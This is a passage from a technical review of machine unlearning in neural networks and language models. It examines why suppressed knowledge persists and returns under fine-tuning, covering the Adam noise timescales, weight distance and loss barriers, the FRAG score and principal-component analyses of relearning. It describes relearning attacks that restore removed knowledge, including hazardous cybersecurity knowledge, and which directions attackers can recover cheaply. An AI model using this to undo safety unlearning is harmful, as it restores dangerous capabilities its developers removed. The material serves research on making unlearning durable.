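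To measure the output, the team had the model generate sequences and calculated what share of the rules in them were deleted ones. This share was half at the start. To measure the representation, they took a sequence, swapped a kept pair for a deleted pair with the same meaning, and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions. A similarity near 1 means the model encodes both pairs as the same symbol. As a baseline, they also swapped in a different symbol. Linear probes led to the same conclusion.

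The team also tested whether the model used these representations to make predictions. In the test sequences, the earlier text contained deleted rules, but only rules that had been kept led to the last token. To predict that token well, the model had to interpret the deleted rules.

Early in fine-tuning, deleted rules almost disappeared from the output at every level. The internal similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Predictions that depended on interpreting deleted rules also stayed good until then, so the model was still using its representations of those rules. But even when the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules.

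Suppression began with the rules that produce tokens directly and reached the topmost rules last. The time needed to suppress a level's rules grew roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher levels take longer because deleting a rule there changes the probabilities of individual tokens less, which makes the first gradient weaker. However, their derivation assumes fixed internal features and works properly only for the bottom level. It is still not known why the same pattern holds at higher levels.

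### Steady pushes and random steps

The team trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps the same sign, $t$ steps move the weight by about $\eta t$. If the sign varies at random, most of the steps cancel and the weight typically moves only $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is then

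$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

For example, at a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steady steps or about 10,000 random ones.

While the model still produces deleted rules, the average gradient pushes against them, so the changes add up. Once the model stops producing them, there is little left to correct, and the updates depend mostly on which sequences are in each batch. Luo and colleagues propose that these later updates, on average, neither preserve nor damage the representations of the deleted rules. The random part of the updates still damages those representations, because nothing in the new data requires the model to keep them.

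If this is right, a tenfold increase in the learning rate should make suppression ten times faster and representational decay a hundred times faster. The team tried learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The three output curves lined up when plotted against steps times the learning rate, while the representation curves lined up when plotted against steps times the square of the learning rate. Neither set lined up on the other's scale. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights also grew as the square root of the number of steps, as it would in a random walk.

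Another possible cause was that cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of deleted rules long after they have vanished from the output, which might eventually damage the representations. To test this, the team changed the loss to ignore any wrong token once it was about 3,000 times less likely than the model's top choice. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

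*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) had already derived two phases with these timescales for plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate $\eta$. Training takes about $1/\eta$ steps to reach the region of lowest loss, then moves along it over about $1/\eta^2$ steps. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) extended the analysis to Adam.

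Their analysis suggests that the slow phase may be partly systematic. Gradient noise also makes Adam drift toward flatter parts of the region, where the loss is less sensitive to changes in the weights. This drift has the same $1/\eta^2$ timescale as a random walk, so the learning-rate test can't distinguish the two. The square-root growth in distance suggests that most of the movement is a random walk, but a smaller systematic part could still affect the representations.

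Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can speed up the loss of representations. Each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so weights that training doesn't maintain shrink substantially over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 100,000 steps. When this was shorter than the time noise took to erase the representations, they disappeared at the rate set by the decay.

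Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values had the opposite effect, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Neither setting changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output. So an unlearning method that keeps a model close to its original weights, to protect its other abilities, may also protect the knowledge it is meant to remove.

### English without French

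Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French, using a transformer with about 34 million parameters. To make the pretraining data, they machine-translated web documents and picked the language of each sentence at random. Then they fine-tuned the model on English alone.

French vanished from the model's output well before step 100. To test whether the model still represented the meaning of French sentences, the team compared its activity on those sentences with its activity on the same sentences after shuffling all but the first and last words. If word order barely affects the activity, the model has probably stopped encoding what the sentence means. The two sets of activity became much more alike only after about 100 steps. Around the same time, French context also became less useful for predicting English.

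This gap is much narrower than the one in the grammar, and its cause is less clear. All the English–French runs used the same learning rate for fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the slow change depends on the square of that rate. Weight decay probably isn't the cause, because it would need about 170,000 steps at these settings and runs without it gave similar results. Training on English may have overwritten weights also used for French. Results for English and Turkish were similar, but when the team fine-tuned larger models to write code in a single formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

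### A shift that hides many facts at once

Training on new data can also hide old facts and later uncover them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown or employer, in half and gave each group one half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

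Recall of the first group collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the first group never reappeared in the data, and finally declined slowly. The collapse happens because questions about the same attribute share their wording, so their internal vectors have a common part. In a simplified model of the network, fine-tuning moves the vector $h$ of every old fact by approximately

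$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the facts' inputs have in common and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. All the old vectors move together, toward the half of the answers that the new facts use. The first group's answers drop below those in the other half, but the differences between individual facts survive.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the vector that identifies a particular fact. This helps at first, while the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it and the old facts become readable again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average score change from the old facts' scores, the collapse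 disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

They attribute the slow decline to interference, as the model's answer for each old fact drifts toward its answers for the new facts most like it. The grammar experiment had no new facts to interfere, which may be why random noise was enough to explain the decay there. An unlearned model that is fine-tuned further could lose knowledge through both interference and random noise.

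Hidden facts don't always come back on their own. When OLMo 2 1B, a public language model, was trained on new facts about invented people with random attributes, its recall of real facts dropped and then recovered. Recall never recovered when the new facts were about real products, whose names hint at their makers. The common shift kept helping the model with those products, so training did not reverse it. Palit and colleagues could still recover most of the old facts by editing the weights.

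### Relearning before and after the representations decay

If intact representations make relearning fast, the advantage should disappear once they decay. Luo and colleagues tested this by taking copies of the grammar model from throughout fine-tuning and retraining each on the full grammar. For each level, they counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in the output, just below the original 50%. They also trained the same network from random weights.

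When retraining started after the fast suppression but before the slow decay, the network relearned deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a random network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. When retraining started from the latest copy, only the top-level rules came back faster than a random network learned them, and rules at the other three levels took longer.

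Relearning the bottom level took longer from every copy than from a random network, even with the level's representations intact. A random network needs very few steps to learn which pairs of tokens can occur, whereas the fine-tuned model first has to undo its suppression of the deleted pairs. At every level, relearning began to slow before the representations decayed, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. These results come from a single run.

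The grammar experiment doesn't show whether suppressed rules return faster than a filtered model would learn them, because it used a random network for comparison. A filtered model here would be one pretrained only on the kept rules. It would already have learned half the grammar, so it might learn the rest faster than a random network. But it would also have learned that the missing pairs never occur, which could slow it down.

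The English–French experiment allows a closer comparison because it included a model pretrained only on English. After 100 steps of English fine-tuning, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long as the model that had never learned French. The bilingual model lost nearly all of its advantage within those 1,000 steps, which covered about 33 million tokens, equal to only 1% of the pretraining.

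This seems at odds with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a model that had once learned Korean relearned it quickly even after training on a far larger corpus. The results may differ because their model still processed Korean text while it copied the oracle's predictions, which may have kept some of its Korean representations in use. The fine-tuning here contained no French. Both experiments used small models, and the English–French result comes from one fine-tuning run.

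Some traces can last much longer. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on German and then switched them to French. After 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as when the models received scrambled input (25.4%). Once the French training was complete, the team retrained the models on German. These models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French.

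The advantage shrank most when Plantinga and colleagues swapped the earliest layers with those of a French-only model. Those layers process basic features of sound, many of which French shares, so training on French probably helped preserve them. The team also kept the learning rate from falling late in training, so the traces didn't survive only because the weights had stopped changing.

The saving can be similarly modest for individual facts. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on other facts for 100 steps, until it had partly forgotten the first ones. Restoring them took about 18% fewer updates than teaching facts it had never seen. A model that had learned a wrong answer to a question learned the right one no faster than a model that had seen the subject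 and the answer only separately. The saving therefore seems to come from having learned the link between the subject and the right answer, and familiarity with the question isn't enough.

Unlearning methods can also damage representations. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent for 100 unlearning requests in a row on a 6-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, then returned to 80.0% after relearning. At six times that rate, it fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%, and the model's internal activity stayed far from its original pattern. But accuracy on the data the model was meant to retain also stayed below 2%, so the method had destroyed much more than the targeted knowledge. Gradient ascent also pushes the weights steadily in one direction, so the damage needn't have come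 from accumulated noise.

### A toy example with two weights

A model with only two weights can illustrate why suppressed knowledge usually returns quickly, and why it sometimes doesn't. The first weight, $a$, turns the input into a feature, and the second, $b$, turns the feature into an output. The output is $ab$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that larger linear networks can behave like collections of such pairs. With continuous training at unit rate, the weights follow

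$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab)$$

Each weight learns at a speed proportional to the other, so a strong feature speeds up the readout.

Suppose first that suppression has set the readout to zero but left the feature intact, with $a$ fixed at 1 and $b = 0$. The gap between output and target starts at 1 and shrinks as $e^{-t}$. The output reaches 0.9 when the gap is 0.1, at

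$$t = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

A model that has learned nothing might start with $a = b = 0.01$. The two weights stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ follows $du/dt = 2u(1-u)$. It starts at 0.0001 and reaches 0.9 at

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)}{0.0001\,(1-0.9)} \approx 5.70$$

Most of this time passes while both weights are tiny and barely affect each other. The suppressed model is about two and a half times as fast because it already has the feature.

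Now suppose that suppression has driven the readout far below zero, to $b = -30$, with $a$ still fixed at 1. The gap starts at 31, so the output reaches 0.9 at

$$t = \ln\frac{31}{0.1} \approx 5.74$$

The feature is as good as ever, yet relearning takes slightly longer than learning from nothing.

These times depend on the starting values and on keeping $a$ fixed. A fixed $a$ represents a feature that many other outputs use, so the rest of training keeps it from changing. If $a$ could move, the model starting at $b = -30$ would flip the sign of $a$ and reach the target almost immediately (at about $t = 0.006$). In a larger network, flipping that sign would ruin every other output that used the feature.

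Letting both weights move can also make relearning slower. From $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, both weights shrink toward zero together and the output never becomes positive. If $b$ starts at −0.9999 instead, the output reaches 0.9, but only at $t \approx 10.7$. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) describes the same problem in larger linear networks that have to reverse something they learned. Training can pass close to a point where all the gradients vanish, which slows it drastically.

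Squared error makes deep suppression look easier to undo than it would be with cross-entropy. With squared error, the push on the output score grows in proportion to the gap, whereas with cross-entropy it has an upper limit. If a logistic function turns $ab$ into a probability, training takes 10.2 units of time to reach 90% with the intact feature and $b = 0$, 12.2 with nothing learned, and 41.2 with the intact feature and $b = -30$.

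How far a readout falls depends on the unlearning loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent can go on pushing with constant strength after a model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, so the answer's score falls in proportion to the number of steps. NPO, the alternative they introduced, multiplies that push by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

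where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, the push falls to 0.2% of gradient ascent's once the answer is a thousand times less likely than before. Gradient ascent can therefore suppress an answer much more deeply, but its constant push also damages the rest of the model sooner.

Deep suppression may still be easier to undo in a language model than in the toy example, which has only one answer to recover. Lee and colleagues' gradient-difference model relearned Korean quickly even though its Korean had been suppressed very deeply, perhaps because a single obstacle blocked many predictions.

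## Does distance between weights predict whether unlearning lasts?

In small image classifiers, networks whose weights end up farther from the original usually resist relearning better, so distance ranks unlearning methods fairly well. Distance is much less reliable for language models, which can stay close to the original and hardly relearn, or move far away and still have the knowledge. Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment gave one reason to expect distance to matter, since keeping the weights near their pretrained values preserved the representations.

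### Distance, basins and barriers

A network with 11 million weights corresponds to a point in a space with 11 million dimensions. In the loss landscape, each point's height is the loss of the network with those weights. Training moves the network downhill, and a basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss.

The simplest way to compare two networks is the straight-line distance between their points, also known as the L2 distance:

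$$\lVert \theta_A - \theta_B \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{A,i} - \theta_{B,i})^2}$$

Tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large distance. Changing each of 11 million weights by about 0.02 moves a network by 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.

Distance ignores the ground between the two points. To examine that, researchers mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$$

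and measure the loss of each mixture as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier, as *BUMP* (2026) defines it, is the highest loss on this line minus the average of the losses at its two ends:

$$\max_{t \in [0,1]} L(\theta(t)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used a version of this test based on error rates. They trained two copies of each image classifier from the same random starting weights, changing only the order of the images and the random distortions applied to them. For all but the smallest network, some mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing. But when two copies of the ResNet-20 network shared the first 3% of their training, the barrier disappeared.

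Fine-tuning starts long after that point, so it usually stays in one basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared networks trained to classify photographs. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were 193 apart with no barrier between them, while two trained from random weights were 815 apart with a clear barrier. Since most unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, an unlearned model should also stay in the original model's basin.

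### Forgotten airplanes

Siddiqui and colleagues tested whether leaving the basin makes unlearning last. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. After ordinary training, they applied a dozen unlearning methods for 100 passes through the data. The forget set contained 500 images, either a tenth of the airplanes or 1% of the whole training set. They then attacked each network by fine-tuning it for ten passes on the retained images plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones, and tested it on the forgotten images left out of the attack.

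The result depended on which images the network had to forget. A typical airplane looks like many others, so a network can recognise it without having trained on that picture. The network retrained without the typical airplanes classified nearly all of them correctly before any attack, so relearning had little room to raise its accuracy. Some methods, such as training on random labels, pushed accuracy on these images far below the retrained network's. But if accuracy later recovered, that wouldn't show that the network had retained information about those pictures, because it could learn to classify them from other airplanes. Randomly chosen images gave much the same result, since most images are typical.

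Atypical images are different because a network has to memorise them to get them right. The retrained network recognised just under 50% of the atypical airplanes, and fine-tuning it on retained images alone left that figure almost unchanged. The same fine-tuning raised several unlearned networks from near 50% to nearly 100%. This happened with circuit breaking, random labels and SCRUB, which pushes the network's predictions on forgotten images away from the original network's. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten images, so these networks must have kept information about them.

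The contrast was even clearer with atypical images from all ten classes. The retrained network's accuracy on the held-out images stayed very low even when the attack included 100 of the other forgotten images, because training on one atypical image does little to help a network classify another. Many unlearned networks still returned to nearly 100% accuracy.

Siddiqui and colleagues also attacked the SCRUB network with test images it had never trained on, and it recognized fewer forgotten images again than when they used retained images from its training set. Additional training on the task in general therefore can't explain the whole recovery. This fits Kodama and colleagues' suggestion that retained and forgotten data may share features.

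The networks that relearned most easily, which had been unlearned with circuit breaking, SCRUB or random labels, also had weights closest to the original's. Two methods that shrink the weights while fine-tuning on retained images moved them farther, and the resulting networks resisted the attack better. Similarly, there was a barrier between the original and the more resistant networks but none between the original and the SCRUB network. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once and compared rankings without calculating a correlation.

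### Pushing the weights away

They then designed three methods to move the weights away from those of the original network. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the retained images. Lee and colleagues' UNDO similarly damages the weights before distillation. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retained images while increasing the distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, or CBFT, raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, which should create a loss barrier between the two networks.

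On CIFAR-10, the first two resisted relearning much better than existing methods. CBFT built a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it was less durable. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicted durability more reliably than the barrier did.

Noise also worked quickly. This table shows accuracy on forgotten atypical images before and after fine-tuning on retained images alone:

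| Passes of unlearning | Weight decay, before | Weight decay, after | Noise, before | Noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 61% |
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 53% | 61% |
| 100 | 42% | 66% | 46% | 59% |

Weight decay, one of the two shrinking methods, needed all 100 passes to give much protection, whereas noise protected about as well after one pass as after 100. But even the noisy network recovered to around 60%, so it probably kept some trace of the forgotten images. After the attack, the network that had unlearned with noise for 100 passes was also less accurate on ordinary test images, classifying 89.6% correctly compared with 92.8% for the one with weight decay. Across all the methods, the most durable networks had the lowest test accuracy.

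Siddiqui and colleagues applied Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to networks that had already unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breaking or noise, and none became harder to attack. TAR was designed for language models that have already been through unlearning. It simulates fine-tuning attacks and trains the model so that its predictions stay uncertain after them. Weight Dist Reg and CBFT, applied in the same way, made the SCRUB and circuit-breaking networks substantially harder to attack. TAR also keeps the network's internal activity close to where it started, which may have kept the weights from moving far, but the published distances don't include TAR.

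The broad pattern held on other image sets and in a larger network, with some exceptions. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance in ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights, though the team had reused the settings from the smaller network. CBFT did poorly on CIFAR-10 but well on a set with 100 classes. A method's effect seems to depend a lot on its settings.

### What a barrier can show

The barrier between the original and the retrained network is weaker evidence than it seems, because it probably results from their separate training runs and may have nothing to do with the missing images. Both networks started from the same random weights, but Frankle and colleagues' results suggest that a barrier would have appeared even if both had trained on all the images, because they saw them in different orders.

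Barriers are rare in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) looked for them between an original model and 46 unlearned versions of it. The barrier was zero for all 42 models that had unlearned by fine-tuning or by the team's own method, although these models relearned at very different speeds. The other four, all made by a method that deletes weights, had a barrier.

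In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) asked instead whether unlearned models are connected to retrained ones. They relied on a finding by Lubana and colleagues (2023) that networks with linear mode connectivity tend to use similar features. Cheng and Amiri tracked scores on the forget and retain sets separately, since a path between two unlearned models should keep loss high on the forget set and low on the retain set.

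On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, general ability stayed fairly stable along the path between the retrained model and most of the unlearned ones, but the measures of forgetting did not change smoothly. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most unlearning methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. NPO was the exception, with a smooth path. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, NPO models recovered far more of the forgotten answers than models that had never learned them. A smooth path to a retrained model therefore doesn't guarantee that an unlearned model will relearn as slowly as the retrained one.

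Models in the same basin can also differ in how easily outsiders can tell what they were trained on. Cheng and Amiri followed a path between the weights of two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU. Forgetting and general ability barely changed along the path, but a measure of whether the articles could be identified as training data swung between its extremes of −100 and +100.

Forgetting also does not grow in proportion to distance. When Cheng and Amiri moved a model's weights in a straight line from the original to an unlearned version, its behaviour stayed nearly the same for much of the way. The model first lost the ability to reproduce the forgotten text word for word, and later the ability to answer questions about it.

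An experiment by Cheng and Amiri suggests that unlearning can become more durable without moving the weights farther from the original model. They averaged the weights of several models along a path between two NPO models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the averaged model recovered less of that knowledge than an ordinary NPO model. If the path was straight, the averaged model can't be farther from the original than the more distant endpoint. Cheng and Amiri attribute the improvement to a smoother loss landscape around the averaged weights.

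### Where the weights change

Chen and colleagues argue that durability depends on which weights change. Their reasoning starts with a single layer that computes $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$. During fine-tuning, the gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activity of the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is silent on retained text, the gradient is zero, and fine-tuning on retained text can't undo a change to the weight. The argument gets weaker if the attacker also has forgotten text, which makes the input active again.

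They turn this into a score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of input $j$ on forget and retain text. The importance of each original weight to the two kinds of text is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij}$ for the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

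$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosines compare the patterns of $F$, $R$ and $D$ across the whole model, regardless of their overall size. FRAG is high when the changes are concentrated in weights that matter mostly for forgotten text. Computing it requires no attack and takes about 25 seconds for a model with a billion parameters.

To test the score, Chen and colleagues unlearned some of TOFU's authors in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models once through the forget and retain sets together. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly once it has the beginning. These are the results for the smaller model and a tenth of the authors:

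| Model | Distance from original | General ability | Extraction strength before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on these authors | 3.3 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Selective pruning | 120 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 111 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

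The model in the first row relearned least, although its weights were much closer to the original's than those of either pruned model. The two models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so their weights never moved far apart. The first-row model never trained on the answers, so it can resist relearning them without being far from the original.

Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.78 between FRAG and the amount recovered, against −0.36 for distance. (A perfect predictor would score −1.) Without the models made by their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. With those models excluded, the correlation for distance was positive in the larger model, meaning that versions that had moved farther recovered slightly more.

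FRAG's advantage may be smaller than this. The paper's listed values for each model's distance, FRAG score and recovery reproduce the correlations for distance. Excluding the models unlearned with the team's own method leaves 24, and for these FRAG's correlation is about −0.4 at best, even if every tie caused by rounding is broken in its favour. Of the 24, 18 had unlearned by ordinary fine-tuning. Their FRAG scores are all almost zero, but their extraction strength rose by between 0.07 and 0.78. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG mainly separates pruning from fine-tuning and ranks the fine-tuning methods poorly.

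Their direct comparisons are better evidence. Forget-retain pruning (FRP), which they built on the same principle, zeroes about 3% of the MLP weights, choosing large ones that matter much more for forgotten text than for retained text. They compared it with selective pruning, an earlier method that removes whole neurons. At nearly the same distance from the original, about 120, extraction strength rose by 0.05 after FRP and by 0.14 after selective pruning. Part of the difference may arise because the FRP model was weaker, scoring 0.37 on general ability against 0.50. But when they compared models of similar general ability, FRP also recovered only about a fifth to a half as much as RMU.

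They also moved the weights without any target, by adding random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen 2.5 14B. This moved the model a distance of 404 from the original, almost as far as FRP's 443, but removed little of the knowledge. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, then to 53.5% after fine-tuning on retained text. The procedure is close to Siddiqui and colleagues' recipe of noise followed by repair, but with much less noise per weight and only one pass of fine-tuning. FRP lowered accuracy to 42.9%, and the same fine-tuning didn't raise it. But FRP also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 78.8% to 66.8%, a larger loss than the noise caused.

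FRP slows relearning more than it prevents it. In a longer attack on the smaller Llama model, extraction strength reached 0.75 after ten passes, close to NPO's 0.82. The model that had never trained on the authors reached only 0.37. Choosing the right weights delayed relearning, but most of the gap between suppressed and never-learned facts remained.

### A sign of durability

Distance between weights can't make unlearning last on its own. If you shuffle the neurons in an unlearned model's MLPs, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the outputs stay the same and the gradients are only reordered. The shuffled model therefore relearns at exactly the same speed, although its weights may now be very far from the original's. Shuffling can also create a barrier. *BUMP* describes the reverse, where reordering one network's neurons to match another's removed the barrier between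 them.

Such moves may still help with privacy. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) considered attackers who compare the original and unlearned models to learn about the forgotten data. The team moved the weights in ways that preserve the model's predictions, which cut these attackers' advantage by up to 92%. They didn't test relearning, and shuffling neurons alone would not slow it.

Weight Dist Reg deliberately increases the distance between weights and makes unlearning more durable, but this doesn't show that distance is the cause. The method also has to keep the loss on retained images low, so the weights can move most freely where those images don't constrain them. The weights that memorised an odd airplane are probably among the least constrained. The method therefore changes where the weights move as well as how far, so its success is compatible with Chen and colleagues'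 view.

Distance can be a good sign of durability without causing it, as a short calculation shows. Suppose unlearning has moved the weights a distance $d$ along one direction from a point where the loss on the forgotten data was lowest. Near that point, the loss rises by about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. Each step of relearning multiplies $d$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, cutting $d$ to a tenth takes about 229 steps.

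In a direction with a tenth of the curvature, unlearning has to move the weights √10, or about 3.2, times as far to raise the loss by the same amount. Relearning then takes 2,301 steps to cut $d$ to a tenth of its starting value, about ten times as many as in the more curved direction. So among models that have forgotten equally well, unlearning may last longer in the more distant one because its weights moved in a flatter direction. Moving farther in the same direction helps much less, since starting ten times as far away only doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point.

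Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, derive a related bound. They define the delay as the excess error on the forget set, added up over the whole of relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they show that

$$\text{delay} \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} \big(L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{end}}\big)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures at the unlearned weights, and the two losses are those on the forget set before and after relearning. Distance doesn't appear in the bound. But it is only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't guarantee slow relearning, and the loss of a deep network isn't convex. Existing methods may also tend to move in unhelpful directions, since *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is concentrated in the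 directions that an attacker can restore most cheaply.

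## How small a change undoes unlearning?

Rounding a model's weights can be a large enough change to undo unlearning, without any training. When fine-tuning undoes it, the fine-tuning mostly reverses changes along a few directions in the model's internal activations, as we would expect if it were reconnecting stored knowledge to the model's output. It is less clear whether models trained on filtered data differ, because nobody seems to have measured how many directions fine-tuning needs to change in them.

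A weight change can be small in size but still involve many directions, which gives it a high rank. Adding faint noise to every weight barely moves each one, but no low-rank update can remove the noise. Restoring the toy model's link between Beats Music and Apple changes one weight by a larger amount, but that change has rank one. The distance account predicts that recovery takes a short move in any number of directions, while the readout account predicts that it takes a move in few directions, even if the move is long.

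### Strong and weak components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the output of every MLP on the forget set and applied principal component analysis. The analysis finds the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on through all 4096 dimensions. The first few components accounted for most of the variance.

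These are directions of activity, not of the weights. But if unlearning changes a matrix's output only along the same $k$ directions for every input, the change to the matrix has rank at most $k$, and an update of that rank can reverse it.

For each component $v_k$, the team measured how much of the change made by unlearning went away again during relearning:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

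Here $h_o$ is the activity before unlearning, $h_u$ the activity after it, and $h_r$ the activity after relearning. A value of 1 means the activity returned fully, and 0 means it did not return at all. Gradient difference moved the activity mostly along the leading components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Along the minor components, unlearning changed the activity less, and fine-tuning reversed a smaller share of the change. NPO and RMU produced the same pattern.

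A single layer shows why strong components might return sooner. Suppose the layer computes $y = Wx$, and unlearning has shifted its response to inputs along $v_k$ by an amount $e_k$. If inputs typically have strength $\sigma_k$ in that direction, the output is wrong by about $e_k\sigma_k$. The gradient multiplies this error by the input's strength again, so each step removes a share of $e_k$ proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. After $T$ steps, the recovered share is

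$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ depends mainly on the learning rate. The time to reach any given level of recovery is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma_k^2$. With $c = 0.1$, a component with a variance of 1 recovers 90% of its change in 23 steps, whereas one with a variance of 0.01 needs 2,303. By the time the strong component has recovered, the weak one has regained only about 2%.

Xiao and colleagues state the same formula as a theorem about deep networks. They assume that the weights move so little that the network responds linearly, and that the attacker's data vary along the same directions as the forgotten data. They also assume that a weight update affects all directions of activity equally, which makes the proof less convincing. Under this last assumption, strong components get larger gradients, but by the team's own analysis unlearning has also moved them farther, in the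 same proportion, so every component should recover the same share per step. The proof asserts the $\sigma_k^2$ rate without deriving it. The formula may still be right, since the single layer does behave this way, but the measurements are better evidence for it than the theorem.

The team also argues that minor components may never return, however long the attack lasts. Leading components probably encode what many examples share, such as a topic or a type of question, so the gradients from different examples point in similar directions. Minor components encode what is specific to each example, so the gradients along them mostly cancel out within a batch. This could explain how training on some facts restores others. If ordinary unlearning mainly disturbs the shared part and leaves what is specific to each fact intact, training on any related data can repair the shared part and restore many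 facts at once. Palit and colleagues found a similar case, in which a common shift hid many old facts but preserved the differences between them.

### Aiming at the weak components

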